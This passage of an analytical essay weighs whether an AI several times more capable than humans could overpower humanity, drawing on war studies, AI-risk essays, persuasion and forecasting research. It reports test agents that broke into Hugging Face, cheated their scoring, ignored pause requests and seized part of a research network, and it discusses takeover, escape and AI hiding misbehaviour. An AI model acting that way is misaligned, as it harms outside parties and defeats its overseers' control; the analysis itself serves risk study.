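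American tanks had thermal sights that could find targets through darkness and blowing sand, and guns that could hit them at long range. Iraqi crews made mistakes that increased these advantages. Many piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them deep into the ground. The loose sand didn't stop American shells, and it helped gunners see where the tanks were. Some units had no proper outposts, so the attack took them by surprise. The thermal sights would have found fewer targets if the defenders had been well hidden and alert, and an attacker with older equipment would have been less able to exploit their mistakes.

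Biddle used comparisons to separate the effects of technology and skill. US Marines with older tanks and thinly armoured vehicles had losses about as low as army units with the newest equipment, so the best technology wasn't essential against this opponent. In exercises in California, army units with modern tanks often lost to a highly skilled training force that imitated a Soviet-equipped enemy. Computer simulations of one battle produced much heavier American losses when researchers removed either the Iraqi mistakes or important American technology. Other analysts, including Daryl Press, disputed how closely the two causes depended on each other.

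If Biddle is right, no fixed number can represent a technological advantage, and k in the contest formula would be larger against careless opponents than against careful ones. A system several times more capable than the smartest human might easily defeat an unprepared society but struggle against one that had secured its computers and rehearsed its response. However, Biddle's evidence is about loss rates, and the coalition would probably have won even against a more careful opponent, though with heavier losses.

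### Stronger states that lost

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined about 200 wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying the size of a side's armed forces by its population. The stronger side won about 71% of these wars, but the weaker side's share of victories rose from 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 20% in the second half, 35% in the first half of the twentieth century and 55% after 1950.

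"Ten times as strong" is less overwhelming than it sounds, because Arreguín-Toft's measure is a product. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent counts as ten times as strong. The stronger side won 71% of the wars, which is odds of only 2.4 to 1. If we treat a typical war as exactly ten to one, the contest formula gives a decisiveness of about 0.4, which is less decisive than a lottery, and the true figure would be lower still if many of the wars were more unequal than that. Weak states that expect to lose may also give in without fighting, so the wars that happen probably include an unusual number of weak states with some hidden advantage.

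Arreguín-Toft explains this by the two sides' strategies. When both sides fought in the same way, for example army against army, the stronger won 76% of the time. When they fought in different ways, as when guerrillas avoided an army built for pitched battles, the weaker side won 63% of the time. The political scientist Andrew Mack had earlier argued that the weaker side is often fighting for survival, while the stronger side can withdraw without endangering its own. Either explanation could account for the American defeat in Vietnam.

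These wars can support opposite conclusions about AI, depending on which side is weaker. At the start of a conflict, people would have nearly all the soldiers, factories and money, so Arreguín-Toft's results suggest that an AI could win without matching those resources, particularly if it avoided the kind of fight that people were prepared for. If the AI had already gained control of most resources, people would be the weaker side, and the same results suggest that they might still win.

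That hope depends on why weaker sides won. Guerrillas usually succeed by making an occupier lose more lives, money or votes than it will accept. An AI might not care about any of these losses. It might also not need to occupy territory or win the cooperation of the people living there, if machines could do their work. But an AI that still relied on people's work would need their cooperation, as an occupier does.

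## Is the right comparison the smartest person or all of humanity?

In each of those wars, organised groups fought each other. The several-fold argument instead compares an AI with the smartest person, who would never have to face it alone. Governments, companies and armies would also oppose it, using their machines and knowledge. If the right comparison is with a group, being a few times more capable than one person may be far from enough for an AI to prevail. But copies of an AI can also work as a group. If enough of them cooperated, people might be unable to contend with them even if each copy were no more capable than an ordinary professional, so the threshold would be lower than the argument assumes.

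### A genius in the Stone Age

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human survival ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She considers systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so her objections apply directly to the argument about AI several times more capable than the smartest person.

Like Henrich, Grace attributes human power mainly to shared knowledge. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. The consequence for AI, she adds, is that someone twice as clever as anyone else alive doesn't get technology that is twice as good, but can only afford a larger share of what everyone else can buy.

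Making better technology takes far more people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with von Neumann working on it. Suppose that each worker contributes one unit of effort and that contributions simply add up. An AI that contributed five units would add 0.005% to the total effort. To replace all the workers, it would have to contribute 100,000 units.

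Contributions don't always add up, however. Grace imagines a scale of mathematical difficulty on which several people can solve problems at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10. Humanity as a whole can't solve a level-10 problem either, so the first AI to do so would surpass all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. Chess may be similar, because adding players helps little if they all miss the same move. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says its writer would bet his life savings that AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single game. Nobody has tried this, but it is a sensible bet.

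A conflict with an AI would involve both kinds of work. Finding an unknown flaw in a computer system is more like the mathematical problem, and building and supplying a force of machines is more like the Manhattan Project. A system a few times more capable than the smartest human might therefore do some things that humanity can't, yet be unable to replace a single large industry.

Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might have none of them. If it earns money, its owners may keep it. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is not enough to let them dominate others. But salaries are weak evidence about who would win a conflict, and Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, the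 two abilities she considers most important. An AI with both would have a much better start than Alice, provided that people let it use them.

Grace also applies the argument about AI to corporations. A large company can do things far beyond any individual, pursues goals that only partly match the public's, and seeks power. By that reasoning, corporations should have taken control of the world, but people have kept them more or less in check. One could answer that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to the police, or that companies aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI then needs to include these points. That seems right, since even the post office is more capable than any individual. A defender of step 2 has to say which further properties make an AI harder to restrain.

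### People with tools

People would also have AI of their own. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a system far superior to all of today's humans in many fields. They argue that this would not settle whether people could contend with it, because the system would face future humans with powerful AI tools.

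Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a plan for a bridge. A long-term goal, such as making a country richer over a generation, requires a strategy that people can't assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Taking over the world is a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI. Both firms have superb engineers, so the second wins easily only if an AI is much better at strategy than the human chief executive.

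They argue that loss of control requires both that someone builds a powerful AI with long-term goals and that, in several key areas, no AI without such goals is powerful. They mainly dispute the second condition. They think the world is too unpredictable for great intelligence to add much to very long plans, though it adds a lot to engineering. They also expect that people could extract useful short-term components from a long-term system, and that short-term AI could help prove mathematically that important software is secure, which would protect it against human criminals too.

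Their evidence about strategy is weak. They cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, in which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees were about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If raw cognitive ability mattered most for strategy, they reason, the executives should have scored much higher. But scores also rose with the size of the firm, from 0.4 for executives with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for those with 25 to 249, which fits the view that intelligence helps in running larger organisations. The tests also measure only one kind of skill, and an AI could be better than people at judging opponents or choosing allies as well.

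Under the contest formula, tools could give people a real chance against a more capable AI, though not an equal one. Suppose an AI is five times as capable as people without tools, both sides have equal resources, and decisiveness (m) is 5. The AI then has a 99.97% chance of winning. If tools make people three times as effective, the capability ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7, and the AI's chance falls to 93%. If m is 2, the same tools reduce the AI's chance from 96% to 74%.

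That result assumes the AI gains nothing from the same tools. If it also becomes three times as effective, the ratio goes back to 5. Barak and Edelman allow for an AI with short-term components of its own, so they need the stronger claim that little difference remains once both sides have the tools. This would be true if the tools provided most of the useful ability and humans were nearly as good at strategy as the AI.

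In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone, as Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would now add nothing. They would expect machines to dominate chess, because winning at it is a short-term goal by their definition, but it is still a warning that a human partner can go from valuable to superfluous within a couple of decades.

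Grace argues that an AI can use a built-in skill more smoothly than a person can use a separate tool, just as someone good at mental arithmetic will do sums that others wouldn't bother to enter into a calculator. This helps with many small decisions, such as finding cheaper groceries, but not much with one large financial choice, because anyone will get out a calculator for that. People with tools would therefore do better in a slow conflict with a few big decisions than in a fast one with many small ones.

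### Using the tools in time

Readers of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, raised further objections. One was that it is hard to tell a tool what to do. In a conflict over computer networks, people would have to define "prevent hacking" precisely enough for a short-term system to act on it, and a gap in the definition could leave them open to attack. An AI pursuing its own plan wouldn't have to explain its goal to anyone.

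Another commenter doubted that society would respond to warnings, and pointed to climate change, where governments and companies have moved slowly despite decades of measurements. AI might be harder still, because developers may be tempted to penalise a system whenever they catch it misbehaving, and it may learn to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Everyone would then see fewer problems and conclude that the penalties had worked. Another participant replied that a badly behaved AI is like a dishonest employee, who harms the company itself, whereas emissions mostly harm other people. Companies therefore take trouble to avoid hiring dishonest employees. How much this incentive helps with AI depends on whether the harm stays with the company that runs the system.

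A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about the danger of advanced AI, notes that if AIs roughly as good as people at software and computer security exist for several years before far more capable ones, the stronger systems will arrive in a world that already has those tools. But many people may not be using them yet. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests ten years as a naive middle estimate of how long AI might take to spread into general use, though it could be quicker because an AI can install itself and train the staff. If use grew evenly over ten years and a much stronger system appeared after two, four-fifths of that adoption would still lie ahead, and the well-defended minority might not protect everyone else.

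### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky makes the opposite correction in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine another planet with a rapidly growing population, comparable in size to Earth's, of highly skilled humans who are trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. They would be a serious threat even if none of them was a genius. Karnofsky thinks AI systems with merely human abilities could become such a population.

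His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes much more computing than running it. He assumes that the first system able to do more or less any intellectual task takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Then

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

The computing power needed to create one system could run roughly 300 million copies of it for a year. That number equals about 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion. The developer could also earn money with the copies and use it to run more.

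The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky takes them from a report by Ajeya Cotra, but he assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same amount of training, the number of copies drops to about 32 million. He points out that using the report's central figures throughout would give more copies, but at a later date. Copies could also do more work in a year than people do, because they don't sleep. A year has about 4.4 times as many hours as a 2,000-hour working year, so 317 million years of running time contain about 1.4 billion working years. On the other hand, recent AI systems often do better when they use more computing on a problem, and if a copy needed ten times as much to do a person's work, the total would be a tenth as large.

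A head count also doesn't account for duplicated thinking. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of an AI as able as a skilled professional but five times as fast. Together they do as much thinking as 5 million professionals, but since copies tend to think alike, some of that work would be redundant. Nobody knows how much, so the table uses several assumptions and compares each result with the 100,000 people of the Manhattan Project, assuming none of those people's work was redundant.

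| Share of the copies' thinking that is redundant | Equivalent number of professionals | Compared with the Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5,000,000 | 50 times |
| 90% | 500,000 | 5 times |
| 98% | 100,000 | equal |
| 99.9% | 5,000 | one-twentieth |

With 90% redundancy, the copies could do four years of the project's thinking in less than ten months, though they would still have to wait for uranium. Even at ordinary human speed, they would match the project. No copy needs to be cleverer than the people it replaces, so Karnofsky's argument, if it works, puts the threshold below "several times" the smartest human's capability.

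Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would turn against people and assumes that they would all cooperate in doing so. Grace thinks the result depends on the total amount of AI thinking and on how much of it serves the AIs' own ends. If all AI systems together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, and if they were as capable as a million human civilisations, they probably could. Most of Karnofsky's copies might spend their time on the work their owners gave them, but if only one in a thousand worked against people, that would still be about 300,000 copies. If the copies didn't cooperate, people could set some against others. Whether AIs would cooperate matters more for competing systems.

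People could also switch off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects that a large population of them could find human allies to rent buildings and servers, or could hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. Limiting the number of AIs wouldn't necessarily help, because if human-level AI used only a little of the world's computing, an AI that escaped would have plenty of capacity left to use and few rivals for it. He says this account is speculative, and it depends on the AIs going unnoticed while they are still few and easy to stop. The numbers show that human-level AI could be a very large force, but not that it could become one without people's consent.

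### Milestones that include groups

Some definitions of advanced AI use groups as the benchmark. A *strategically superhuman* agent, for example, is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, the kind of work that generals, statesmen and heads of large companies do. It must be able to carry out plans as well as make them, so its resources count. A brilliant program might qualify if it controlled a rich company, but not if it ran on a laptop with no money.

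Genewein and colleagues also set a high bar for superintelligence, which must do better than large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly matching the median person at most cognitive tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. A superintelligence must reliably outperform them in, say, a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

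| Milestone | What the AI must surpass | Resources of the human side |
|---|---|---|
| Several-fold threshold | the smartest human, by a few times | usually unstated |
| Strategically superhuman agent | the best human groups at strategic action | whatever they really have |
| Superintelligence, as defined by Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | technology of 2010 |

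If the group has 30,000 experts, it does 300,000 years of work, and the AI has to outdo that in one year. A single system thinking five times as fast as the smartest person does five years of work in that time, so it falls short by a factor of 60,000. But 30,000 copies of an expert-level AI, each ten times as fast, would match the group if they coordinated as well as the experts and didn't duplicate one another's work. If 90% of their work were redundant, it would take 300,000 copies, which is about 0.1% of Karnofsky's 300 million, not adjusting for their tenfold speed. A system "a few times more capable than the smartest human" could therefore be far below this bar or well above it, depending on how many copies are running.

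Neither milestone fully shows whether people could contend with an AI. The experts of 2010 lack the AI tools that real opponents would have, so a system could beat them and still lose to people today. The experts also work on one problem at a time and don't try to switch the AI off.

The strategic milestone allows for both, but it has drawbacks. It comes close to defining an AI as too strong if it would win, without specifying what abilities it would need. It also compares the AI with the best human groups one at a time, and an agent could be better than any army or company and still lose to an alliance of them. The milestone becomes harder to reach as people get better tools, so AI could improve for years without reaching it, unless the AI benefits just as much from the same tools.

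### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find security weaknesses and meant them to work separately, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody claims that these agents were several times more capable than the smartest human across many kinds of task, so the case is evidence about systems below that level.

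The number of agents mattered because they worked together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they divided up the work, continued what others had begun and pooled computing from separate tests, which took them well beyond what any one might have done alone. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 17,613 actions from July 9 to 13, or about one every 25 seconds on average. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and pursued whatever seemed useful to the group, whereas Barak and Edelman had expected systems trained on short tasks to keep to them. But the agents did this for days, not the years that a long-term plan would take.

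The agents were also a poor example of collective intelligence. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat that gave them the answer to any task in the test. But they believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained this way, and most of those who joined the attack did so to learn how the program worked. OpenAI was using a different version, which didn't check for cheating. Hundreds of copies spent days on a problem that did not exist, and their scores did not improve. Nearly all of their thinking about it was redundant. Agents also obstructed one another and ignored requests to pause. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

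Hugging Face detected the agents sooner than OpenAI did. It cut off their access on July 13, two days after they entered its main systems, and disclosed the attack on July 16. It had help from AI, since Fortune (2026) reports that it first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's Opus model. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI began investigating after an alert on July 19 and discovered the next day that the agents were its own, nine days after they had entered Hugging Face's main systems. By then they had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison, in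 *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. The first message between agents dates from May 12, almost ten weeks before the company understood what was happening. One of its teams noticed the messages in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. The alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems. The company had capable people, the right tools and the necessary information, but not in the same place at the same time. Critics of Grace, and of Barak and Edelman, have this weakness in mind. The harm also extended beyond OpenAI,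 which weakens the comparison with a dishonest employee.

Institutions still stopped the agents by ordinary means. Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI ended the tests and locked away the model that had led the attack. Neither company had to outthink 700 agents, because Hugging Face controlled the systems under attack and OpenAI controlled the computers the agents ran on. This case supports Grace's point about the advantages of an established society.

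It is much harder to say what would happen with stronger systems. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products, which made the agents' task easier. But the agents were not trying to escape from human control for good, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were also conspicuous, since their activity in early July had caused one of OpenAI's internal services to fail. A more capable system might avoid such mistakes, or copy itself to computers that its developer couldn't turn off, and a two-day response might then be too slow. The outside investigators looked almost entirely at the agents' behaviour during one week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked, so the evidence about its defences comes mainly from the company.

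## Where does more intelligence stop helping?

Some tasks have a *ceiling*, a level of performance that no amount of ability can exceed. For example, a system far more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face would still be no better than a child at calling a coin toss. Ceilings are another reason greater capability might make no difference, but their consequences for people are the opposite of those of saturation.

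Under saturation, the result levels off because people already lose almost every conflict. It could also level off because extra ability achieves very little. Suppose a five-fold system has a 60% chance of prevailing over people and a thousand-fold system has a 61% chance. Capability beyond a few times human level would matter as little as it does under saturation, but people would win about two conflicts in five against either system, so step 2 would be false.

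A whole conflict with such a low ceiling would be unusual. In Jerdee and Newman's model of luck, chance would have to decide four out of five contests to limit an infinitely good player to winning 60% of them. Low ceilings on particular tasks are easier to find, and people could exploit one if an AI had to do that task to win. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a task may leave little room above human performance because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Most of the proposed limits on AI concern hard tasks.

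### Errors that grow

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Weather is the usual example. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on historical averages.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simpler case. A ball moves without friction between three round disks, each with radius R and at least a distance L from the others. Imagine two possible paths for the ball, side by side and a tiny distance d₀ apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles, leave it in slightly different directions and spread further apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R, so after N bounces it is at least

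(2L/R)^N × d₀.

If R is 2 centimetres and L is 5, the gap grows fivefold with every bounce. A gap the width of an atom becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics rules out predicting much further, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

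Someone who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after about four bounces. Measuring to the width of an atom, which is a million times as precise, would add only eight more, because each fivefold improvement in precision adds one bounce. If politics and war behaved like this, a vastly more capable AI could predict events only slightly further ahead than people can. Heninger and Johnson also think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how strongly chaos in individual neurons affects what a person does.

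Heninger concedes that good pinball players get around the problem by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that reliably returns it, so it spends little time among the disks. Readers of the LessWrong version of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* thought this concession ruined the argument. One quoted a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue. Another argued that fast reactions can make up for poor foresight. A pendulum balanced upside down will stay up if its pivot vibrates fast enough, without any need to predict which way it would fall. Experimental fusion reactors similarly use fast but fairly simple controls to hold chaotic plasma in place.

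*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that chaos can't rule out planning by an AI, because people plan successfully in a chaotic world. To show that an AI could do no better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are. Anyone who expects science to keep advancing should doubt that they have.

But steering a chaotic system requires continuing access. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one participant said that anyone who knows a chaotic system's state and how it works can guide it with a tiny influence. Another replied that this holds only while the influence continues, and that opponents who can react faster may cancel each push even if they are less intelligent. The second participant also suggested that a person influenced by a weakly superintelligent system might recover by spending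 time out of its reach. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a secret plan laid years in advance but a much smaller one to a system that can keep watching and adjusting, so people would gain a good deal by cutting off its access.

### Exact answers and good enough ones

A delivery driver who wants the shortest round trip through ten towns has about 181,000 routes to choose from. With 20 towns there are about 60 quadrillion. Known methods are much quicker than checking every route, but the work still grows exponentially in the worst case. If each extra town doubles the work, a computer five times as fast can handle about two more towns in the same time, and one a thousand times as fast can handle ten more.

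Some skeptics of AI risk have concluded that no machine could get far ahead of people, because most interesting problems are extremely hard in theory. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* breaks their argument into steps and disputes nearly all of them. The proofs of difficulty usually concern methods that guarantee the best possible answer in every case, and few real problems need that. To win a conflict, for example, a system only needs better answers than its opponents have. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also very hard in theory, but computers beat people at both without playing perfectly.

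Branwen also points out that one can often change the problem. Warehouse robots may navigate less well than human workers, so engineers put lines or barcodes on the floor. He cites von Neumann, who reportedly hoped to predict the stable parts of the weather and control the unstable parts.

Encryption can be a strong limit of this kind, but it may protect little. Trying every key of a 128-bit cipher takes up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. Since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, making an attacker a thousand times faster helps only as much as shortening the key by ten bits, and trying every key would still be impractical. Unless someone found a flaw in the cipher, people could keep a secret from a system far more capable than they are. But documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency obtained secrets without breaking the ciphers. It intercepted computers in the post and planted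 bugs in them, tapped private cables between data centres, and obtained keys through legal orders or break-ins. A hostile AI could look for similar methods, so people would have to guard the computers and the staff as well as the key.

### Work that takes time

A participant in the pinball discussion notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. If those later steps take exactly a year, designing the vaccine five times as fast saves 1.6 days out of 367. Designing it a thousand times as fast saves less than ten hours beyond that. Other people can be the bottleneck too. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a customer support agent, who can't finish a conversation faster than the customer can talk.

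Computer scientist Ed Felten gives a much larger-scale example on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Computing power doubled about every 18 months for several decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold gain, yet its effects on society were gradual. People value computing for benefits such as better health, and each doubling of computing power improves health only a little. Felten compares the result to a savings account that pays 1% interest.

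This is good evidence that an enormous gain in one input doesn't necessarily transform everyday life quickly, but weaker evidence about a contest between people and an AI. Felten's other example is the roughly linear rise in chess programs' Elo ratings, which he considers a modest return on more than 30 years of exponential improvement in hardware and algorithms. But that rise was enough to take programs far beyond the best human players. The computers Felten describes were also tools that had no effect until people found uses for them, whereas an AI agent could look for uses itself.

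A hostile system could avoid some of the waiting. It wouldn't need a regulator's approval, and it might choose methods that involve little physical work. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), which draws on research into human expertise, Kaj Sotala says he thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security largely from existing material, and could test its understanding of people against the vast record of conversations online. Physics would probably need new experiments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took only days and built nothing physical. A system that needed factories or laboratories would probably face much longer delays, which would give people time to respond if they noticed what it was doing.

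### The room above human experts

Sotala mainly asks how far an AI could exceed human experts. According to the research he reviews, experts rely on detailed mental models, which they build through practice with quick and clear feedback. Chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters get that feedback and become reliable, but stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often don't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two leading researchers on judgement, concluded that such forecasting was impossible.

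Some people forecast much better than others over shorter periods. Tetlock later ran a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date. The best participants, known as *superforecasters*, were more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified data. The contest measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. Answering 50% to every question earns 0.5. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and other participants 0.37. By the end of the second year, superforecasters had reached 0.07.

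A forecaster who scored 0.07 on every question would have given a probability of about 81% to what happened each time. Perfect foresight would add only 19 percentage points on questions of that difficulty. But a better forecaster could also see further ahead. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away.

Sotala expects AI to have room to improve beyond this level. People can typically handle about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will unfold, while computer models can include thousands of variables. The size of the birth canal and the energy that brains consume have limited human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly that limit. Within the human range, extra intelligence seems to keep helping. In a long-running American study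 of people in the top 1% of ability, 3% of the highest quarter had tenure at a leading university, compared with 0.4% of the lowest quarter. *Intermediate Superintelligence* raises the opposite possibility, because computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplication but by much less at chess, and their lead might be smaller still in open-ended work. The essay leaves this undecided.

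Sotala concludes that an AI couldn't plan a whole conquest in advance, but might still win by adapting to events faster than people. This fits Kahneman and Klein's description of warfare, like poker, as a field where good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. Sotala also considers it plausible that an AI could take over within days or weeks, but his support for this is much weaker. He mainly argues that nobody has established a minimum time for a takeover, which leaves the possibility open but gives little reason to think it likely.

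### A prediction with a definite scope

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are critics of the idea of superintelligence, argue that chess is a misleading guide to how far machines can outperform people. They say machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. In many other areas, they think much of the error is "irreducible" because the events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit.

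They predict that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think this holds particularly for teams of humans, especially those using simple automated tools. They admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as overconfidence in forecasting or impatience in persuasion.

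If they are right, a system many times more capable at science and programming would gain little advantage in two activities that a conflict with people would probably involve. It could not predict political reactions much better than a good team of analysts, and it could not easily persuade a guard to open a door.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a non-political topic.

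The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

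| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points | AI's effect as a multiple of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation after coaching, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers estimated the ability of each of 275 people, the best was a coached debater with an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below AI. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

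These results show that skilled human persuaders had not reached the limit of what a short text conversation can do. They don't refute the prediction, though, because the debaters wrote alone, without the teammates and tools that the prediction allows, and people gave up nothing by changing a rating. Another of the experiments involved real money, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but they considered the cost small and noted that people often give to charity voluntarily. A better test would be persuading an employee to hand over the passwords to a secure system and risk losing his job.

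The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, since one would expect no lead if the best-prepared humans were near a limit on persuasion. But it undermines another part, because speed mattered a great deal in a task where they thought it would not.

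AI was 1.4 times as effective as the strongest human group at changing opinions, a modest margin compared with the several-fold advantage in question. Nobody knows whether a system several times as effective as those debaters is possible. In important settings, people could remove much of the AI's advantage by limiting how fast and how much it can write, though these limits would be harder to enforce against a system that had escaped human control. One AI can also hold far more conversations at once than any debater.

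### Forecasting

Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting tournaments, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027. On September 5, an AI won one of its seasonal Metaculus Cups for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

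A single tournament is weak evidence, because luck affects who wins. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen and so has some interest in its success, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Preseen came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer. One of its developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the betting site Kalshi over seven months, a 55,000-fold gain. The record is extraordinary, but people hear about the most successful bettors and not about the many who lost money.

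ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, is probably a better guide. In July, the institute found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also describes AI as level with the best superforecasters. Matching people is compatible with the prediction, which was about meaningfully outperforming them. The Cup also covered many subjects besides geopolitics, and it didn't test AI against an organised team of forecasters with their own tools.

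AI's speed also helps with forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that an AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take its author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If people are close to the limit of what anyone can forecast, more research should soon stop adding accuracy, and AI scores should level off near those of the superforecasters. If AI clearly outperforms them over the next year or two, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about forecasting. AI has caught up quickly so far, but it is too early to say whether it will surpass the superforecasters.

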